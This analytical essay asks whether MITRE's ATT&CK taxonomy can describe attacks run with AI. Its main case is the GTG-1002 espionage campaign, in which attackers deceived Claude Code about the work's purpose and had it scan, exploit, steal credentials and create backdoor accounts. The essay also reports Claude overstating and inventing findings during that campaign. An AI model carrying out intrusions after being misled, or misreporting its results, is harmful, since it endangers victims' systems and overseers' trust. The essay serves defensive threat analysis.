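# Can existing taxonomies of attacker behavior describe attackers who use AI?

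## What attack taxonomies record

An attack taxonomy is a shared catalogue of what attackers do to computer systems. Security companies use different vocabularies in their reports about break-ins, and a catalogue with fixed names and numbers lets readers see when two reports describe the same behavior. The best known is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE has published since 2015 and updates about twice a year. Defenders use it to describe intrusions, plan exercises and check which kinds of attack their monitoring would detect.

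MITRE based ATT&CK on the work of human attackers, who type commands, run tools and write malware. Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have published accounts of attacks in which a language model did some or most of that work. These attacks include espionage, extortion, fraud and a breach of government data. Whether ATT&CK can describe attackers who use AI depends on what it records about any attacker and how reliably analysts can match an account of an attack to ATT&CK's entries.

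### How ATT&CK is built

ATT&CK began as an aid for scoring exercises that MITRE's researchers were staging in 2013 on a heavily monitored part of their own corporate network. One team imitated known intruders, another tried to detect them, and both needed the same list of behaviors to work from. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the main measure of success as a question: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" The first public version had 96 techniques, mostly for attacks on Windows.

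The catalogue describes behavior at four levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as Credential Access, which means getting hold of account names and passwords. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, such as OS Credential Dumping (T1003), which means copying the login details that an operating system holds. A sub-technique is a specific variant, such as copying them from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins (T1003.001). A procedure is how a particular attacker did it. Strom and colleagues give the example that APT28, a Russian state hacking group, might use the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into that process and read its memory. This one procedure involves three entries (PowerShell, process injection and the login process's memory). MITRE describes procedures in free text and gives them no IDs, so anyone can count and compare attacks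 down to the sub-technique, but not by the details peculiar to one attacker.

The current release, version 20, came out on October 13, 2026. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise part, which covers ordinary corporate and cloud systems. Smaller parts cover phones and industrial control systems. Older texts give 14 Enterprise tactics because they predate April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE's April *Updates*, 2026).

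Three other kinds of entry link the techniques to actual attacks. A group entry summarizes what analysts know about a named set of attackers, and a software entry does the same for a piece of malware or a legitimate tool that attackers have used. A campaign entry lists the techniques that attackers used in one operation and has an ID such as C0062. The Enterprise part of version 20 has 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns.

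Nearly all of this comes from observed attacks. MITRE's curators work mainly from published incident reports, and each technique on a group's page needs a public source that explains how the group used it. Strom and colleagues allow some exceptions, such as methods that professional testers have published and that attackers seem likely to copy. Relying on observed attacks keeps speculation out, but it also means that the catalogue lags behind new attacks, because someone has to carry out an attack, someone else has to notice it, and a third party usually has to write it up.

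When MITRE's curators consider a new behavior, they ask what it achieves, how attackers perform it and whether defenders would need a different way to detect or stop it. If the answers match an existing technique, they widen that technique instead of adding a new one. One example in the design document is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The curators noted that attackers have software for this and are unlikely to do it by hand, but still filed it under the broader technique of exploiting a public-facing application. By the same reasoning, an AI that carries out a familiar technique does not create a new one.

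ATLAS, MITRE's sister catalogue to ATT&CK, is meant to help people defend systems that contain AI, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research center. Its entries treat AI as the target, so an intruder who uses AI to break into an ordinary network falls mostly under ATT&CK.

### From a report to a list of IDs

Mapping means assigning technique IDs to the actions in a report or a log. *Introducing MITRE ATT&CK for Cyber Threat Intelligence Training* (Pennington, 2024) sets out the five steps MITRE teaches analysts. They find a behavior in the text, mostly by looking for verbs; research it if it is unfamiliar; decide which tactic it served; pick the technique or sub-technique; and compare the result with a colleague's. In one example, a report describes malware that connects to an outside server through an unusual port and then waits for orders. Waiting for orders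 points to the tactic Command and Control. The analyst finds two techniques under it that fit, one for the type of protocol (T1095) and one for the unusual port (T1571).

Real reports are denser than that. Pennington gives trainees half an hour for a report on an intrusion with 21 highlighted behaviors, and the answer key lists four IDs for one short passage about the phishing emails. Software can help, but analysts still do most of this work by hand, according to *Constructing Multi-Label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging* (Crossman, Dodd and colleagues, 2026).

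The first problem is vague reports. If a report mentions phishing without saying whether the email carried a link or an attachment, the analyst can only assign the parent technique. Strom and colleagues warn against guessing the missing details. For example, control traffic over the web protocol HTTP normally uses port 80, but an analyst should not record port 80 unless the report states it. So two identical intrusions can get different IDs if one is reported in more detail.

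Analysts also disagree with one another, and several teams have measured how much. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. They checked agreement on samples with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.68, even after the annotators had gone back over nearly half of the sentences. Agreement stayed below the team's threshold of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques in the data. The annotators ignored sub-techniques and chose among 211 labels, which made their task easier than that of an analyst who uses all 706 labels in version 20 of ATT&CK.

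Scores of this sort can flatter the annotators. Della Penna, Natella and colleagues (2025), in *CTI-HAL*, report an agreement of 0.70 on a similar scale for a set of reports about one Russian group. For one of those reports they also give the raw counts. One annotator marked 22 passages and the other 19. By one way of matching the text, 11 of these were the same passage, and on 8 of the 11 the two chose the same technique. The agreement score only covers the passages that both people marked, so it leaves out everything that one of them saw and the other passed over. A comparison of whole lists is harsher. In *AnnoCTR* (2024), another set of annotated threat reports, the techniques that two annotators found in the same document matched at an average F1 of 54%. (F1 combines two rates, the share of one list that appears in the other and the reverse, and is 100% when the lists are identical.)

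Forced fits are harder to count. Pennington tells trainees that some possible techniques are missing from ATT&CK and always will be, and that some behaviors are not techniques at all. An analyst with 706 IDs to choose from will still be tempted to pick the nearest one. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the scale. Two researchers reviewed 147 mappings that the team had already made carefully, checking whether each behavior matched MITRE's official definition. They changed 25 and dropped 9, nearly a quarter of the total. Some of those were surely ordinary slips, and the published counts do not separate slips from forced fits.

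Automated mapping gives very different results depending on the set-up. The best of the seven open models that Ryan and colleagues tried reached an F1 of 0.22 on their sentences. In *CTI2TTP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) got 58% from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when they gave it whole reports and asked it to reason step by step. They got 87% from the same model by having it first list single actions, then propose several techniques for each, and finally check every proposal against the passage in the report and MITRE's definition. Newer models should do better than these older ones. But the experts who produced the second study's answer key agreed at a kappa of 0.76, so even a perfect score would mean only that the software had matched one defensible reading.

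Mapping directly from system logs avoids the vagueness of reports, but individual commands can be ambiguous. A command that deletes log files, for example, may be routine cleanup or the destruction of evidence. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026) therefore links each action to the ones around it before asking a model to identify the technique. Across 347 simulated attacks on Linux, the best locally run model tested included the right technique in its first five guesses 67% of the time, and a leading commercial model did 24 to 28 percentage points better.

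A difference of one or two IDs is very weak evidence of how well ATT&CK handles AI-run attacks, because two competent people mapping the same human intruder would differ by more than that.

### One intrusion at two speeds

In an invented example, an attacker steals a mid-sized company's customer files in six steps. In the first version, a person does every step by hand over three working days. In the second, the same person gives an AI agent the company's name and a set of tools, then leaves it unattended. The agent writes an email, reads what comes back and chooses each next step itself.

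| Step | Tactic | Technique | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email with a booby-trapped attachment reaches an employee | Initial Access | T1566.001 | Day 1, 10:00 | 0 min |
| The employee opens it and a PowerShell script runs | Execution | T1059.001 | Day 1, 10:12 | 12 min |
| A scheduled task restarts the attacker's program after each reboot | Persistence | T1053.005 | Day 1, 15:30 | 13 min |
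| The program copies passwords from the computer's memory | Credential Access | T1003.001 | Day 2, 11:00 | 19 min |
| The attacker logs in to a file server with one of them | Lateral Movement | T1021 | Day 2, 16:45 | 27 min |
| The files leave over the channel that already carries the attacker's commands | Exfiltration | T1041 | Day 3, 14:20 | 48 min |

The first twelve minutes are the same in both versions because an employee has to open the attachment. After that, the human attacker needs another two days and the AI agent needs 36 minutes. Both versions get the same list of technique IDs. A second analyst might add User Execution for the employee's click and Valid Accounts for the stolen password, but would add them to both.

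To show the difference in the mapping, a careful analyst could mention the timestamps from the victim's logs in the free text, but ATT&CK has no standard place for them. The 2020 revision of the design document lists nineteen fields for a technique, including the platform, the permissions the attacker needs, the data sources and the mitigations. None records the attacker's skill, how long the step took or who chose it. MITRE has since added some techniques that concern AI, and an analyst who knew about the agent from another source might add one to the mapping, but the six actions on the company's network would keep the same IDs.

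### Four questions for the cases

The example suggests four things to ask of any mapping of a real attack in which AI took part:

1. Does every action have an entry?
2. Does the mapping tell this attacker from an ordinary one?
3. Does it record who or what made the decisions?
4. Does it help a defender to detect the attack, or to decide what to deal with first?

MITRE built ATT&CK for the first and the last of these. The 2013 exercises needed a list that had no large gaps and that defenders could match to what their sensors detect. A catalogue of actions built for those two may do badly on the other two without being defective.

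Even without AI, attackers are hard to tell apart by their techniques alone, because most of them use the same few. In the incident reports that Ryan and colleagues labeled, ten techniques made up about half of all the labels. Defenders do compare groups by their techniques, and MITRE encourages this, but Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an attack on that basis alone. If AI lets a beginner use the same techniques as an experienced group, the records of their attacks will look more alike than before.

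Only one rule in the catalogue comes close to addressing decisions. It puts techniques that people performed directly on the group's page, and anything malware did without their involvement on that malware's page. This works as long as people make the choices and software carries them out. But an AI agent that reads a directory listing and picks the file server as its next target is software doing something the group's page was meant to record a person doing. An analyst could justify putting that step on either page, but neither would show that the agent made the choice.

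Even in detection, where ATT&CK should be strongest, a technique ID is only a start. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that mapping rules to techniques does not by itself show how deep or how good the coverage is. A rule may catch one way of carrying out a technique and miss others. Many techniques also look like normal work. Employees log in to file servers all day, for example, and an alert for every login would overwhelm the people who review alerts.

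The IDs do not show how fast an attack moves, and speed matters here. Lupinacci and colleagues recount that investigators worked out the techniques behind the SolarWinds compromise, an espionage campaign that came to light in December 2020, only months after the first break-ins. By then the evidence had long been in the victims' logs. A late mapping can still help defenders find and remove an intruder who stays for a year. In the invented case, an alert on the scheduled task would give the company's analysts almost two days to stop the person before the files go out, but 35 minutes to stop the agent.

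## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, mapped twice

In mid-September 2025, investigators at Anthropic noticed that someone was using the company's Claude models to break into organizations' networks. Over the next ten days they traced and banned the accounts involved and warned the organizations affected. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-1002. Anthropic and MITRE have since each mapped the campaign to ATT&CK, Anthropic from its own records and MITRE from what Anthropic had published.

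### What the people and the AI did

The attackers chose about 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

The operation ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write programs. The attackers connected it to outside tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of linking models to other software. Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The attackers' own programming went into several MCP servers, the programs that provide these links. Through them, Claude could run commands on remote machines, control a web browser, analyze code and check whether an exploit had worked. The attackers also misled Claude about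 the purpose of the work.

Anthropic describes two sequences in enough detail to show who did what. In the first, Claude scanned a target's systems and found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a web server send requests for them. Claude wrote an exploit, confirmed it worked and reported the result. After a person read the report and approved the attack, Claude broke in and started listing the services on the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

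In the second, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials. It copied account details and password hashes (the scrambled form in which systems store passwords), created a backdoor account and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. This took two to six hours, and a person spent another five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. People picked the targets and approved three kinds of steps: going from scanning to exploitation, using stolen credentials to move further into a network, and choosing which data to take and keep. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

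The 80 to 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say what unit it counted. It inferred the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. People accounted for at most a seventh of the working time in the two sequences above, and more likely about a twentieth. Their share of the consequential decisions would be much larger, because Claude needed a person's approval for each one.

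Anthropic is also unclear about what handled orchestration, meaning choosing, ordering and linking steps. In one paragraph of the November report, Claude is the orchestration system, which splits each attack into tasks and gives them to other instances of Claude. In the next, Claude is an "execution engine", and the framework around it keeps track of the attack and moves it from phase to phase. If the second description is right, ordinary code that the attackers wrote did a good part of the coordination.

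Anthropic's later account, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), attributes more of the campaign to the model. It reports that Claude decided what to probe next without waiting for the operator and adapted to unexpected infrastructure, but that a person directed the final download of the stolen data.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic said in 2025 that this was an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

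### Thirty techniques or twenty-six

Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, mapped the campaign from summaries of what the company had seen the attackers do with Claude. They count 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. Their article names three of the 30, all used inside a victim's network: logging in to other machines through SSH, a standard protocol for controlling a computer remotely (T1021.004); exploiting flaws in the network's internal services (T1210); and compressing or encrypting stolen data before removing it (T1560).

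MITRE added its own entry for the campaign, C0062, in version 19 of ATT&CK in April 2026. The entry cites only Anthropic's full report and the shorter post, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, and the machine-readable version, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, lists the same 26. MITRE did not formally revise the entry in version 20, where its only changes to existing Enterprise campaigns were patches, such as fixes to typos and links.

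| | Anthropic's mapping | MITRE's entry C0062 |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Summaries of the attackers' activity on Anthropic's products | Anthropic's report and post of November 2025 |
| Version of ATT&CK | 18 | 19 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 30 | 26 |
| Tactics | 13 of 14 | 8 of 15, or about 10 if Valid Accounts counts toward every tactic it belongs to |
| Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004) | Yes | No |
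| Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | Yes | No |
| Archive Collected Data (T1560) | Yes | No |

The totals differ by four, which is within the usual disagreement between analysts. The missing tactics matter more. MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement (going from one machine or system in a network to others), but none of the 26 rows in its list belongs to the Lateral Movement tactic. The list also has no rows for Execution, Command and Control, or Impact. Anthropic's list lacks only one tactic, so it must cover at least two of these three.

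Much of the gap comes from how much detail each side had. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Claude took SSH keys from internal systems and access tokens from cloud services, used them to move through a victim's cloud environment, and compressed tens of thousands of stolen records. The November report has none of these details. It describes Claude trying stolen credentials on internal databases, logging systems and other services. MITRE filed that under Valid Accounts (T1078), which ATT&CK does not class as lateral movement.

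MITRE's curators could not have known about the SSH logins, and guessing would have broken their rule. But they could have added the parent technique, Remote Services (T1021), and another analyst might well have done so. ATT&CK has entries for SSH logins, stolen private keys and tokens from cloud services, so the omission is not evidence that the catalogue lacks the relevant techniques. Still, because of the omission, someone who searches ATT&CK for campaigns with lateral movement techniques will not find the best-known case of an AI moving through a network.

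### Where the AI appears in MITRE's entry

Most of the 26 IDs would also fit an intrusion that didn't use AI. Attackers have long scanned for vulnerabilities (T1595.002), exploited public-facing applications (T1190) and created backdoor accounts (T1136.001). The AI appears in two of the IDs and in the free text.

One of the two is T1588.007, obtaining AI tools, which MITRE uses to record that the attackers got access to Claude Code. It belongs to Resource Development, a tactic that MITRE describes as creating, buying or stealing resources to support an operation. The technique's definition, as reproduced in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers attackers who use AI to write phishing messages, research vulnerabilities, improve malicious scripts or produce fake images and video. An attacker who had a chatbot translate one phishing email could therefore get the same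 technique ID as GTG-1002.

The other is T1683, Generate Content. MITRE applies it to the notes Claude kept during the attack, which listed the services it had found, the credentials it had stolen and its progress. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) describes content that supports phishing, social engineering, financial theft or the creation of accounts. Most such content is meant to deceive, so a reader who saw only the ID would probably think of fake emails. Claude's notes were for the attackers themselves, so that one operator could take over from another and the campaign could resume after a break.

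The free text is much more informative. In 22 of the 26 rows, MITRE describes work that Claude Code did, usually with the phrase "the adversary used Claude Code to". A reader can see that AI was involved at nearly every stage. But the adversary is the subject of every sentence and Claude is the instrument. For instance, MITRE writes that the adversary "used Claude Code to create a local backdoor account", which would be true whether the attacker ordered the account or learned about it later from the agent's summary.

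Only two rows in MITRE's mapping indicate who made a decision. Under Automated Collection (T1119), MITRE notes that Claude collected data without human direction. Under Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567), it notes that the adversary reviewed and approved a summary before the data left. The mapping omits the approvals for exploitation and for the use of stolen credentials, which Anthropic describes at length. In the machine-readable file, each of the 26 techniques has a score of 1, whether Claude spent hours on it or a person did it.

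The entry also has no row for the attackers' deception of Claude, although MITRE mentions it in the summary. That part of the campaign belongs in ATLAS, so a full mapping would need both catalogues.

The entry also omits speed. It dates the campaign to September 2025 but gives no duration for any step. According to Anthropic, Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic had first published the rate as thousands per second and corrected it a day later. Even the corrected rate is far faster than a person could type.

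It is also hard to tell which of the attackers' attempts succeeded and which failed. MITRE's summary lists exfiltration among the attackers' operations "at approximately 30 entities", so a reader could easily conclude that they stole data from all 30. No row mentions the credentials that did not work.

### Rows that fit badly

MITRE filed the servers through which Claude reached its tools under T1584.004, which MITRE's *Compromise Infrastructure* (2020) defines as taking over someone else's servers. In all 15 of the page's other examples, the attackers used hijacked machines or websites, such as an Israeli job portal from which one group controlled its malware. But MITRE writes that the GTG-1002 adversary "operated dedicated penetration testing servers", and nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that these were hijacked. T1583.004, from MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020), looks like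 a better fit because it covers attackers who set up and run their own servers.

Even the better ID would miss what was unusual here. An MCP server is software and can run on the same computer as the agent. The attackers built their framework for this purpose, which puts it closer to Develop Capabilities (T1587), the technique for malware and exploits that attackers write themselves. The free text in this row mentions coordinating several tools at once and keeping operational state between sessions. This is the closest MITRE comes to describing orchestration in the 26 rows, but the ID attached to it, T1584.004, is for hijacked machines. MITRE's detection advice for that ID is to scan the internet for signs of attackers' control software, which would probably not reveal an agent's tool connections.

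Two more rows seem to be in the wrong phase of the attack. MITRE lists mapping a target's network topology (T1590.004) and gathering details about its databases and workflow systems (T1592.004) under Reconnaissance, the tactic for research that attackers do before they break in. In Anthropic's account, Claude did both inside a network that the attackers had already compromised, which would make them Discovery. Anthropic describes this activity under the heading "Reconnaissance and attack surface mapping", and the curators may have followed the heading. The phase affects where a defender would look, since internal scanning leaves far more traces in the victim's logs than outside research does.

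The mapping to T1567 is debatable. MITRE describes the data as leaving "over Claude", and stolen data that Claude read did pass through Anthropic's service. But Guru and colleagues later reported that the final download went to the attacker's own machine.

Counting the notes filed under Generate Content, four or five of the 26 rows are doubtful. This is a little below the rate at which Das and colleagues corrected their own careful mappings of ordinary threat reports, so the campaign does not seem to have been unusually hard to map. The curators could fix all the doubtful rows except the one for the tool servers by picking another existing ID. That row can't be fixed this way because the IDs offer a choice between stolen and rented servers, and neither describes software that lets a model run an attack.

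### Similar breadth with people at the keyboard

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months before the GTG-1002 report, describes another Chinese actor with almost as wide a range of tactics. This actor attacked targets in Vietnam for nine months and appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. It used Claude in 12 of the 14 tactics, while GTG-1002's techniques covered 13.

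The Vietnamese campaign used Claude mainly as an adviser and programmer. The attackers had it write tools for scanning Vietnamese networks, improve their password cracking, implement exploits, analyze their scan results and plan lateral movement. Anthropic describes the campaign in a single page, where it calls Claude an "assistant". It does not say who entered each command, but the roles it lists for Claude (technical advisor, code developer, security analyst and operational consultant) imply that people ran the tools and carried out the attack. Anthropic also regards GTG-1002 as the first documented attack that an AI carried out at scale largely without human intervention, which would make little sense if the Vietnamese campaign had worked the same way.

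Both campaigns included scanning. The actor in Vietnam had Claude write a scanner, evidently ran it, and brought the results back for analysis. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude ran the scanner, read the results and went on to look for a flaw. Both are Active Scanning (T1595). The first campaign might also get a Develop Capabilities ID for the writing of the scanner, and both would get T1588.007 for access to Claude. MITRE's phrase "used Claude Code to scan" could describe either with little change. The totals of 12 and 13 tactics are close, but the 12 are tactics in which Claude helped people, and the 13 are tactics in an operation that Claude mostly carried out.

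The attackers' skill is also hard to infer from the IDs. Anthropic says the actor in Vietnam had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. It calls GTG-1002 well resourced and professionally coordinated, but the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and a much weaker attacker could be given the same IDs for using such tools and stolen passwords. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's scale for how concerning an actor's use of AI is. They attribute the score to how the group chained its techniques together, which neither list of IDs shows.

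### What outsiders can check

Security researchers quickly questioned the November report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some called it "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident. The headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) suggests that researchers particularly doubted the degree of autonomy. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also reported that several independent experts were skeptical.

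The most concrete complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as an attacker's internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organizations can look for in their own logs. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted this with an advisory on Chinese espionage that the US cybersecurity agency and partner governments had recently issued, which included detailed indicators. Without them, Murray wrote, defenders cannot tell whether they were victims too. A security consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

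This complaint seems right to me as far as the public is concerned, and the ATT&CK mappings do not make up for it.

A company that finds a port scan and an odd login in its logs can match both to C0062, but also to hundreds of other intrusions.

A commentary in SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic and describes the actor as having a "likely China nexus". The SC Media commentary also put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent of the 30 targets, and suggested that either the targets' defenses had worked or the AI had serious limitations. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how often human teams succeed against similar targets.

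When a US senator voiced alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its models look, but the report also shows attackers getting past the company's safeguards.

Anthropic's June 2026 article adds some detail. It contains no technical indicators either, but Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic shares them with partners in government and industry. That may help those partners, but it does not let independent researchers test the account.

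MITRE's entry for the campaign, C0062, does not corroborate Anthropic's account, because every row cites Anthropic's report. Reliance on one investigator is not unusual in ATT&CK. Among the other campaigns MITRE added in version 19, the entry on Operation Digital Eye cites one report, while the entry on the 2025 attacks on Polish energy facilities cites four reports from three organizations. Comparing the two mappings of GTG-1002 can reveal a missing tactic or a badly chosen ID, but an error in Anthropic's account of what happened would probably appear in both.

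## Anthropic's mapping of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's mapping of GTG-1002 is a small part of a June 2026 article covering 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. Mapping that many attackers in the same way makes it possible to ask whether those with similar lists of techniques are similarly dangerous.

### From account activity to technique IDs

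Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and through its own investigators. It banned more accounts than these over the year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to map. For each account they produced a summary of the activity, extracted the behaviors it described and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques. That is roughly two thirds as many entries as the Enterprise part of version 20 has. (The comparison is loose, because about 1 percent of the observations come from the part of ATT&CK for phones.)

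Each observation probably records that an account used a technique, however many times it did so. Accounts averaged 16.7 observations, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. If observations included repeats, the average number of observations would be much higher than the median number of techniques. So someone who wrote fifty malicious programs may have added only one observation under malware development, the same as someone who wrote one.

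An observation also doesn't show whether Claude carried out the technique or only wrote code for it. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecommunications company Verizon, used most of the same data and explains that the mapping includes both. So the dataset lacks the distinction that separated the Vietnamese campaign from GTG-1002.

All 13,873 observations matched an entry in ATT&CK, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue covers what attackers do with AI, because the method all but guaranteed a full match. Guru and colleagues chose accounts that they could map and then looked in the summaries for tactics and techniques, so a behavior without an ID had little chance of becoming an observation. They list three behaviors that have no ID: autonomous orchestration of a whole attack, real-time decisions about where to go next, and execution that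 an AI directs without human intervention. By their account, GTG-1002 did at least the first two, but neither appears as an unmapped observation.

A fair test of coverage would start from a random sample of banned accounts and list everything the attackers did, including whatever didn't fit the taxonomy. It would also measure how often behavior was forced into a category that didn't really describe it. The article doesn't report how often two people mapping the same account agreed, or how many mappings a second reader would have changed. If these mappings needed correcting as often as Das and colleagues corrected their own, more than 3,000 observations would be doubtful.

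### Mostly malware, rarely lateral movement

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks.

| What the attacker used Claude for | ATT&CK entry | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Developing malware | T1587.001 | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | T1027 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | T1005 | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | T1562 | 54.9% |
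| Hiding code inside legitimate processes | T1055 | 30.3% |
| Moving through a network | Lateral Movement (tactic) | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Defense evasion appeared in 84.4 percent of accounts. Four tactics that usually come late in an attack (privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact) together made up only 8.7 percent of observations. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, the system that manages accounts in most corporate Windows networks, were also less common than ordinary intrusions would suggest.

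The third row of the table shows that a technique ID can leave it unclear what an attacker did. Guru and colleagues take the T1005 figure to mean that attackers harvested data from compromised systems. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, take it to mean that attackers pulled data from their own systems. The first reading is closer to ATT&CK's definition of the technique. But if over half of the accounts had used Claude to search victims' computers, it would be strange for so few to have used it to move between those computers. More likely, many of them asked for programs that steal files, which they would run later or sell.

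The figure of 54 accounts also needs care because it includes only those that used Claude for lateral movement. Others may have moved through networks by hand, with ordinary tools, where Anthropic could not see them. Some may not have got that far, for example because Anthropic banned them while they were still writing malware.

Guru and colleagues found that account discovery rose by 8.9 percent and automated exfiltration by 6.2 percent between the first and second halves of the year, while capability development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. They conclude that attackers are moving from preparation towards work inside networks, since someone who lists the accounts on a network must already be in it.

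That reasoning probably holds for an agent that is actually listing accounts, but a program written to list them could get the same ID before reaching any victim.

The changes are also small. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and report that the median was 16 techniques in both halves and that the share of late-stage tactics stayed low and stable. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter post published the same day, omits these qualifications and says that attackers' use of AI shifted towards activity inside systems. The data fit a slight shift, but they would also fit a change in what attackers wanted their malware to do.

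### How ARiES scores an attacker

A list of techniques does not rank attackers, so Anthropic devised the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It adds up three components:

- Threat, from 0 to 35 points, is about the attacker. It covers how clear their intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence suggests about them and how they try to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, also from 0 to 35, is about the model. It covers how far the model can enable the harm the attacker asked for, and which product they used. Claude Code and the API (the interface through which other programs use Claude) get the most points, because they can automate actions.
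- Impact, from 0 to 30, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

Claude grades the attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools. Among other things, it considers how much expertise the work requires and whether the tools are custom-made or off the shelf. The total puts each account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. The article does not give the cut-offs between tiers.

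The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any one of these components will fail. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve attention, including those where a component is missing or unknown. Two invented accounts show the difference. Each component is divided by its maximum before the three are multiplied.

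| | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable malware author, no known victim | 28 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 0 of 30 | 56 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 |
| Clumsy attacker, one minor victim | 14 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 12 of 30 | 40 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 |

Multiplication ranks the clumsy attacker first and gives the malware author a risk score of zero. Addition ranks the malware author first, so investigators would look at that person before anyone had used the malware. Guru and colleagues give a second reason to use addition. A novice experimenting with a coding agent could accidentally produce an exploit that can spread by itself, and Anthropic would want to know about it even though the novice had no malicious intent.

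In practice the malware author would probably get some points for Impact, since that component also counts potential consequences. The larger problem with adding the components is that very different cases can get the same total. A score of 56 could belong to this author or to a less capable attacker who had already done damage. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict success.

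### Skill, breadth and risk

Security teams often judge attackers by their technical skill and by how many techniques they use. In Anthropic's data, both are only weakly correlated with the ARiES score. The correlation is 0.28 for skill, calculated after removing skill from the score so that it was not compared with itself, and 0.27 for the number of techniques. Each could account for about 7 or 8 percent of the variation in scores.

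Attackers' skill was also not closely related to the number of techniques they used. According to Anthropic, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as GTG-1002, which had a risk score of 100, and several low-risk accounts used more.

This is strong evidence against ranking attackers by counting IDs. Even if ARiES is a poor measure of danger, a count that ranks several low-risk accounts above a state-sponsored group that broke into government systems doesn't help much in deciding whom to investigate first.

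The finding about skill is less certain. Claude has to infer skill from what people type, and an expert who gives short instructions may look like a beginner. Such errors weaken a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong. The choice of accounts could also weaken it, because the skilled attackers in the data may be the careless ones. Careful, skilled attackers reveal less about their purpose and victims, so they are less likely to get caught or to leave enough detail for a mapping.

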